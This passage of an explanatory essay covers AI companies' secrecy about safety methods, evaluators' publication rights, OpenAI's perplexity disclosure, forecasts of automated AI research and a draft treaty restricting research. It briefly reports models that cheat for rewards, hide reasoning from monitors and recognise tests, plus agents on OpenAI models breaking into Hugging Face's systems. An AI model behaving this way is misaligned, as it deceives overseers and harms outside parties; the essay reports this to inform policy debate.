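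A commenter on *I Would Have Solved Alignment* also argued that if an idea is correct and necessary for building very capable AI, somebody else will eventually publish it. A safety researcher can think about the idea privately until then and discuss it openly afterwards, and the field loses nothing it would have needed earlier. This works well for safety research that one person can do in a few months, but badly for research that needs many people or several years, because most of those people can't start until the idea is public. The commenter preferred to decide case by case, but admitted that this was stressful and that he would never know whether he had decided correctly.

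### Safety methods that stay inside companies

Large developers also keep safety research to themselves, often for less principled reasons. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people there worked on safety, mostly on practical problems such as hate speech and biological weapons, and that the company had not published most of this work. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company did publish most of its research on risks to human survival. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he met resistance when he tried to publish work that drew attention to such risks. These accounts are compatible because they describe different kinds of research and different teams.

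*On closed-door AI safety research* collected these statements and added some from unnamed staff. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said approval had become harder to get, especially for a paper that described a problem without a solution. Two researchers at Anthropic said staff were generally free to publish safety work, but that teams weighed its usefulness against the time needed to write it up.

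According to the post, lack of time probably explains why most unpublished safety research stays unpublished. A company may also consider a result too minor for a paper, or fear that it would help attackers. A more unusual concern is that future models trained on papers about deceptive AI systems may become more likely to deceive people, although developers could remove such papers from the training data instead of withholding them.

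But companies can also profit from keeping safety methods secret. Business customers want reliable models, so a method that makes a model more reliable is worth keeping from competitors. If a new law required certain safeguards, a company that already had them could comply sooner than its rivals. A company may even hide a good method that is expensive to use, because customers would ask why it wasn't using it. The post has no direct evidence that AI companies hide methods for these reasons. Its best parallel is an April 2025 study by Sandhaus and others, who interviewed people in the self-driving car industry about why companies rarely share crash data. The interviewees said their companies treated safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

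When companies withhold safety methods, users of other companies' models may lack a safeguard that a competitor has already developed. Safety teams also repeat each other's work. Outside researchers have to guess what the companies are doing, so they may repeat a finished project or neglect a problem that they wrongly assume a company has solved. One possible benefit is that a company that can't copy a rival's safety methods has to hire its own experts, who may understand the methods better when they put them into practice.

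Companies could reduce the duplication by sharing information privately. In a March 2025 agreement arranged by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft promised to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. The public description doesn't mention methods for making models safe, which the other companies' safety teams would need most.

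### Who decides what evaluators can publish

A developer can also let outsiders inspect its secrets and publish only their conclusions. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control. Days later, OpenAI said these evaluators should have editorial independence.

Anthropic and OpenAI were privately asking for more control than this, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), published on 13 October. Two people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors, so they discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

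Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it sought only the right to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. Reuters had also seen a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such terms are normal in business, but details of how an AI company trains a model may be both its most valuable secret and the best evidence of whether the model is safe.

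A developer may influence a report without removing any text, because evaluators want future access to it and its competitors. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, went to OpenAI to investigate. They had planned to spend two days there but needed six, and received a more complete set of records only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. The researchers also changed its structure, emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings, but said they had kept in mind the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting evaluators after an accident.

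On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of compute and training, was commercially sensitive.

The first big test came from a separate project, started earlier, in which METR spent about 11 weeks studying whether Anthropic's progress was accelerating. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and thought that much of the acceleration came from using AI in the research. It also found that a risk report Anthropic had published in August understated the acceleration overall.

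METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take most of the assessment on trust. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

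Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and would also give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. When it released the report, METR said the public had to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal.

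McCandlish's argument is reasonable for redacted pages that describe methods rivals don't have, but weaker for evidence that would only confirm how fast Anthropic is moving. Outsiders can't tell how much of each was redacted, and METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second team with the same access could check METR's interpretation without making the evidence public.

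On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other evaluators: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of access to some internal resources, including source code, training data and partly trained models, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to check whether models could secretly work against their developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out what Apollo can publish:

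- OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.
- Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.
- Apollo can publish something an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.
- If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

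The right to report a refusal is useful because a company that blocks evidence has to do so in public, but it doesn't help if Apollo never learns of the evidence. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to and can withhold information to protect its intellectual property. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so the magazine is not a neutral observer. But Mowshowitz, who welcomed the agreements and thought the four evaluators were good choices, also concluded that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September.

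### OpenAI's perplexity scores

Later in November, OpenAI disclosed figures that companies normally keep secret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a measure of how well the company's models since GPT-3.5 had learned to predict text, and proposed that developers use it to agree on limits.

When a language model reads a text, it gives a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average, over all the tokens in the text, of

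−log(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 50% and 25%. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69 and 1.39, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 1.04. A perfect predictor would score 0. Researchers test models on text outside the training data, since a model could do well on familiar text just by memorising it.

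OpenAI reported scores on its own internal computer code. Microsoft, which has access to the same test data, then added a score for one of its models. The last column assumes natural logarithms and gives the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) of the right token:

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
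| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began to produce major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Pachocki associates these small differences in score with large changes in what models can do. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could reason usefully in steps. Since scores fell below 0.8, OpenAI's models have become far better at mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki says that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and he doesn't know what will appear next.

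The scores also fell much faster in 2026. OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term research and more compute, and only partly to automated research, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. Pachocki thinks that AI could produce a sudden run of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it recently did in mathematics, and that safety research would probably not keep up.

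He therefore wants developers to agree on a maximum score that none will exceed until they can better understand and monitor their models. To go further, they would have to meet a concrete condition, such as developing a replacement for today's practice of checking a model's reasoning text for signs of trouble, and they would then set the next limit. He also wants shared rules for testing models near the limit before anyone uses them, because he expects models to get better at recognising tests.

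OpenAI admits that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of its position, but considers shared safety measures more urgent. Rivals can learn from the figures that large gains in pretraining were still available in 2026, though not how OpenAI achieved them. News of that kind helped other developers follow GPT-3. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, developers who know a close rival's capability can also take fewer safety precautions, which is one reason to combine the disclosure with a limit.

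A limit on training compute has to keep falling as methods improve, but a perplexity limit can stay the same because it applies to the result of pretraining, however little compute was used. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, made a similar point in comments that Mowshowitz collected.

The biggest weakness of a limit on perplexity is that it misses improvements made after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without improving its perplexity. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores on OpenAI's graph. A limit slightly below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, including its first reasoning models. Without a second limit for later training, developers could respect the first one and move their effort to later training.

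Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte text into 250 tokens and scores 0.80, while another splits it into 200 tokens and scores 1.00. The total error is 200 in both cases, so the models predict the text equally well, although the first appears 20% better. Microsoft's model uses OpenAI's tokens, so its scores can be fairly compared with OpenAI's. For other companies, Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, suggested dividing the total error by the number of bytes instead of tokens.

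That solves only part of the problem, because companies would still need to use the same test data. OpenAI can't easily hand its private code to Google or Anthropic. A shared public text could end up in the companies' training data and inflate their scores. An outside body could run every company's models on a secret test set, but the companies would have to trust that body with unreleased models.

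Some of any text is impossible to predict, so the score has a floor, and nobody knows its value either. The floor affects how much a given improvement means. If it were 0.60, going from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove about a fifth of the avoidable error, while going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of what remained. If it were 0.30, the same two steps would remove about 12% and 17%. Developers choosing a limit would have to guess how large a jump in ability a further drop of a few hundredths might bring.

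Other critics doubt the measure or the data. According to PYMNTS, researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate, since a model can predict a false sentence well. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, suspected that the shape of OpenAI's graph might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, but notes that OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text. He also questions whether lower perplexity caused the breakthrough in mathematics, because much else about the models was improving at the same time.

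Mowshowitz, Nathan Calvin and others called on Anthropic to publish its own scores. Calvin suspected that similar figures were among the evidence Anthropic had redacted from METR's report, though he had no inside information. He argued that OpenAI's disclosure proved such figures couldn't be very sensitive, but a company with a larger lead or a different method might have more to lose. Anthropic had also just sold shares to the public, and Mowshowitz thought securities law might make it risky to release such figures before 14 December. Pachocki had not proposed a number for the first limit or a date for agreeing on one.

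## Interviews, forecasts and proposals: what experts expect

A developer that hides its methods or test scores usually still sells the model. It could instead keep the model for its own research, which would leave outsiders with very little to study.

### Whether companies will release models that can do AI research

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 of the 182 researchers invited, held in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics. The interviewer asked them to suppose that AI could significantly speed up AI research, and then asked whether companies would release such systems or keep them internal.

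Of the 20 experts who clearly addressed the question, ten expected companies to keep the models internal and four expected public release. The other six gave mixed answers, for example that it would depend on the company. Field and colleagues also report that 17 of the 25 experts expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for their own use. This category is broader, so it probably includes some of the people who gave mixed answers.

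The interviewees' reasons are more informative than the totals:

| Reason | Points towards | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| A released model would help competitors | Keeping it internal | 12 |
| Scarce compute is worth more for research than for serving customers | Keeping it internal | 10 |
| Others could copy or misuse the model | Keeping it internal | 6 |
| Companies need revenue and investors | Release | 10 |
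| Governments would step in | Release | 7 |
| Some companies' culture or business model favours openness | Release | 6 |
| Outside specialists would find more valuable uses | Release | 4 |
| Secrets would get out anyway | Release | 3 |

One former employee of a leading company guessed that $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries. If so, selling access would have to bring in ten times the cost of the compute to match the value of the research. A startup founder replied, in effect, that companies have to raise another $20 billion every year and that investors want to see revenue grow. A PhD student described a compromise in which a company never releases its largest model but uses it to train cheaper ones for sale, so that rivals could distil only from those.

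The sample is too small and hand-picked for the 50% figure to represent AI researchers in general. Ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts or recommendations. One person devised the categories, and Anthropic's Claude sorted the answers into them.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sold, and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. More than two dozen sources described debates about whether to keep future frontier models internal and whether to train new ones at all. Outsiders had some idea of these models' abilities because an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old.

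Most of the interviewees who expected secrecy thought companies would want to stay ahead. The Axios sources were more worried about control. They described models that cheat to earn rewards in training and hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them. The sources are anonymous, and worried employees may be the most likely to talk to a reporter, so we can't tell from the article how common their view is. Anthropic told Mills that it might hold models back even at a cost, but that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

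How withholding a model affects the pace of AI progress depends on what the company does next. If it uses the model for research, the frontier may advance faster, because compute that would have served customers is free for experiments. If it stops training new models, as some insiders want, its progress slows and its rivals catch up.

### What two forecasts assume about secrets

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay predicting a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence. In its chapter on security, "Lock Down the Labs", he estimated that American companies' algorithmic secrets could soon be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more compute. He thought export controls on Nvidia's chips raised Chinese developers' compute costs by perhaps 3×, so he considered the secrets a bigger advantage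 than the controls.

His estimate depends on how long the lead lasts. He assumed that algorithmic efficiency improves about 3.2× (half an order of magnitude) a year. At that rate, a two-year lead gives a 10× efficiency advantage and a four-year lead gives 100×. A four-month lead, the recent average gap between open-weight and closed models, gives only about 1.5×.

Aschenbrenner expected American companies to be years ahead because he thought rivals would learn very little from them by legitimate means. The leading companies had stopped publishing their advances, and he believed almost all frontier progress now happened inside them. He also expected developers to run short of training text, so that progress would require new methods that rivals could not copy from old papers.

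The short lags since then don't by themselves refute him, because he also predicted that China would obtain the key secrets within 12 to 24 months unless security improved greatly, and theft would also produce short lags. But DeepSeek seems to have worked out much of the approach behind o1 on its own, so independent discovery may be easier than he assumed.

Nobody has tested how valuable well-guarded secrets would be, because the security Aschenbrenner wanted was never put in place. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach's later review of the essay's forecasts, finds that commercial deals and looser export controls differed from the response Aschenbrenner expected.

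Tighter security would also slow the leader. Aschenbrenner gave 10% as an example of a slowdown worth accepting, arguing that an advantage built at 90% speed is better than one that rivals steal immediately. Over two years, the leader would lose about 2.4 months of progress at that rate. Its lead grows only if the security sets rivals back by more than that, and the field as a whole slows down either way.

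*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) gave secrecy a different role. Its scenario, offered as a best guess, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain whose models do more and more of its research. The effect is described with a progress multiplier, where 1.5 means that the company improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027 and 10 by the middle of that year. The multiplier applies only to algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress in the scenario, so a multiplier of 3 roughly doubles the overall pace.

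In the scenario, China's leading developer starts about six months behind OpenBrain. Chinese spies regularly pick up algorithmic secrets, but the developer's weaker models slow its research. Stealing the weights of Agent-1, OpenBrain's research model, would speed up Chinese research by nearly 50%, but China waits and steals the next model, Agent-2.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on what reaches the rival. Suppose the leader begins six months ahead and keeps the same multiplier for a year. The table gives its lead at the end of the year, measured in months of progress at the speed of research without AI:

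| Leader's multiplier | Nothing reaches the rival | Rival learns every result six months late | Rival steals the research model at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | 30 | 18 | 6 |
| 10 | 114 | 60 | 6 |

With a multiplier of 3, the leader makes 36 months of progress in the year. A rival without the stolen model makes 12, so the lead grows from 6 months to 30. A rival with the model would also make 36 if it could run as many copies, but China would make fewer because it has only about 12% of the world's AI compute in the scenario.

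*AI 2027* resembles the first column until the theft and moves towards the last one afterwards. The middle column is closer to what happened with GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, which rivals matched without any known theft, but AI did much less of the research in those years. If rivals keep learning of advances after the same delay, a leader with automated research still extends its lead, but more slowly.

The scenario also explains why a company might stop selling its best research model. Rivals could buy access and use it too, which would reduce the company's speed advantage. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, rates the security of weights and algorithmic secrets separately. Stealing weights means copying several terabytes unnoticed, while an employee can simply remember a method and leave with it.

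### Whether automated research would run that fast

Chan and colleagues think it plausible that the same feedback loop, in which AI improves the software behind AI, would produce at least some speed-up. They also say that shortages of compute for experiments and the difficulty of fitting AI into the way companies already work could dampen it.

These limits matter more as the multiplier rises. If researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments that AI can't shorten, even an infinitely fast AI researcher could only double the pace. For a multiplier of 10, such delays must take up no more than a tenth of the time research takes today. Choosing experiments better could reduce the delays by making some experiments unnecessary. Eleven of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed named compute as a possible limit, though some of them saw it as an engineering problem that more chips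 would solve.

Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, as Kokotajlo and colleagues accept. In their example, ordinary research would reach diminishing returns and physical limits after 5 to 10 years, while AI with a multiplier of 100 would reach them after 18 to 37 days. A high multiplier therefore affects the timing of the gains more than their maximum size.

In the *AI 2027* scenario, the latest version of Agent-1 doubles the pace of algorithmic progress by January 2027. METR's finding of a doubled pace at Anthropic, which it attributed largely to AI's part in the research, is a rough check on that forecast. The two figures measure different things, but the scenario's early multipliers no longer look extravagant. METR's finding does not support the scenario's other assumption, that rivals will fall behind unless they steal.

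### A draft treaty to restrict research

In November 2025, four MIRI researchers (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) published the full text of a proposed treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely.

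The treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Both limits are low. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would forbid a run of that size. Governments would also locate existing AI chips and monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025.

These limits would not constrain capabilities for long if methods kept improving. If efficiency grew 3× a year, as the older estimate has it, a training run at the limit in five years would produce a model as good as one that takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations now, which is comparable to the largest runs so far. At Epoch AI's guess of 10× a year, this would take less than two and a half years. Small, unmonitored groups of chips would also become more dangerous. Sixteen H100s need about two years to perform 10²⁴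 operations. With methods nine times as efficient, they could train an equally capable model in less than three months.

Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts research as well. It covers:

- better training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to train a model outside monitored facilities
- better manufacturing of AI chips
- faster or more efficient AI chip designs.

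Member states could not fund, teach or publish work the treaty prohibits. A new international office would decide which restricted research to ban and which to allow under supervision. It could also extend the rules to other approaches, including the kind of brain-inspired AI Steven Byrnes expects.

The article on chips seems broad enough to cover Google's Frozen v2, even though that chip would only run finished models. Scher and colleagues worry that more efficient chips make a secret data centre easier to hide because they use less electricity.

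They cite several legal precedents. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 makes some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in a private company. Nobody knows whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped a 1979 case about an article on the hydrogen bomb before the Supreme Court could rule. Export law treats telling a foreigner about controlled technology as an export, which may need a licence. Until 1996, American arms-export rules restricted private work on cryptography. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 still lets the government issue secrecy orders like those of the Second World War.

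Most of these rules control who can learn or use a result, whereas the draft treaty would stop people from looking for one. A closer parallel is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to guidelines that ruled out especially dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. But those guidelines were voluntary and ruled out only a few kinds of experiment, while the treaty would stop much of what AI companies do.

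### How governments would look for secret research

Scher and colleagues propose monitoring researchers as well as hardware, because chips are physical objects made in a few factories, but a researcher can work out a new training method on an ordinary computer. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Under the proposal, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

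Inspectors would check that training runs between the two limits used only approved methods, and would treat an unfamiliar method as evidence of banned research. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and an offer of asylum for themselves and their families. No confidentiality contract could stop them from reporting a breach. The precedent for dealing with unemployed experts is more generous than the one for secrets. An international centre founded in 1994 found peaceful work for former Soviet nuclear scientists so that they wouldn't need to sell their skills.

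A government with credible information could also request a surprise inspection. Inspectors would get access within 24 hours, with at most 20 inspections a year in any one country. But every inspection would need the consensus of the treaty's Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. If consensus has its usual meaning, either country could block an inspection of its own sites. The two would then have to rely on their own intelligence services, which they are expected to use anyway under the draft.

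Scher and colleagues think spies would probably notice a large secret project, but are less confident that spies would notice a few researchers with common hardware and a new idea. If Byrnes is right about how little compute a brain-like method requires, such small groups are the ones a ban would most need to stop.

### Objections and answers

Opponents doubt that anyone can keep ideas secret. Three of the people Field and colleagues interviewed mentioned staff moves, espionage and parallel discovery. The Algorithmic Bridge, an opinion newsletter, adds that a country that steals a bomb design still has to build the bomb, while someone who learns a mathematical breakthrough can use it almost immediately. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner answered similar doubts by arguing that only dozens of people in a company need to know the details of a given breakthrough, and that trading firms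 protect secrets an employee could explain in an hour.

His reply addresses leaks but not parallel discovery. A treaty could prevent parallel discovery by stopping the work, but only if nearly everyone joined. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that a pact between the two countries alone might hold for a couple of years. The six-month estimate is consistent with recent replication lags.

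A ban would also block useful work. FlashAttention made language models cheaper to train for hospitals as well as for anyone trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that their treaty would sacrifice some benefits. They would exempt work on specific applications, such as drug discovery and self-driving cars, and let officials revise the boundaries. The exemptions would protect a researcher building a better medical model, but not one developing a general method that would help medicine among other fields.

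Officials would find those boundaries hard to draw. Field and colleagues asked about "red lines", thresholds that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments. One forecaster told them that the more concrete a red line is, the less it relates to the danger people care about. A former employee of a leading company said that a line drawn too early would hold back beneficial work and one drawn too late would be useless.

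Scher and colleagues would rather governments act too early than too late, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. They argue that once a model can do AI research, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new models, which they accept would be more invasive. In August 2025 they thought existing models did not obviously have that ability, so their draft concentrates on training. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this assessment is already out of date.

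Some interviewees thought that enforcing red lines would take authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. The draft gives them grounds for concern, since it would have governments monitor researchers' employment and would permit military attacks on AI facilities as a last resort. A footnote suggests exploring whether deliberate work on superintelligence could count as a crime against humanity. Scher and colleagues answer that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear publications. They also say that narrow powers, international checks and transparency would limit abuse, but these safeguards are much less specific than the powers themselves.

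Power could also become more concentrated. The treaty would give two governments most of the say over AI. Scher and colleagues think having no treaty would be worse, because between one and ten people might then control superintelligence. Six of the interviewees feared a similar concentration of power in whichever company, country or group first automates AI research. One way this could happen, according to Chan and colleagues, is that a company that needs few human researchers also has few people inside who could object to a dangerous decision.

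That answer works only for readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Anyone who thinks it is decades away would be accepting new surveillance now to prevent a concentration of power that may never happen. Chinese support may be hard to get for the same reason. A professor in China told Field and colleagues that Chinese companies mainly want to make money from applications, and that people there think an intelligence explosion is years away. Scher and colleagues admit that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt.

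Many researchers would prefer to start with disclosure. Almost everyone Field and colleagues interviewed favoured some form of transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far companies have automated their research and more information about internal models. Unlike the shared limit on perplexity that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed, reports would not slow anyone directly, but governments would learn from them whether a limit was needed. The reports would also cover internal models, which release dates do not reflect. Scher and colleagues would begin with transparency too, as the first stage of a gradual move to the full treaty.
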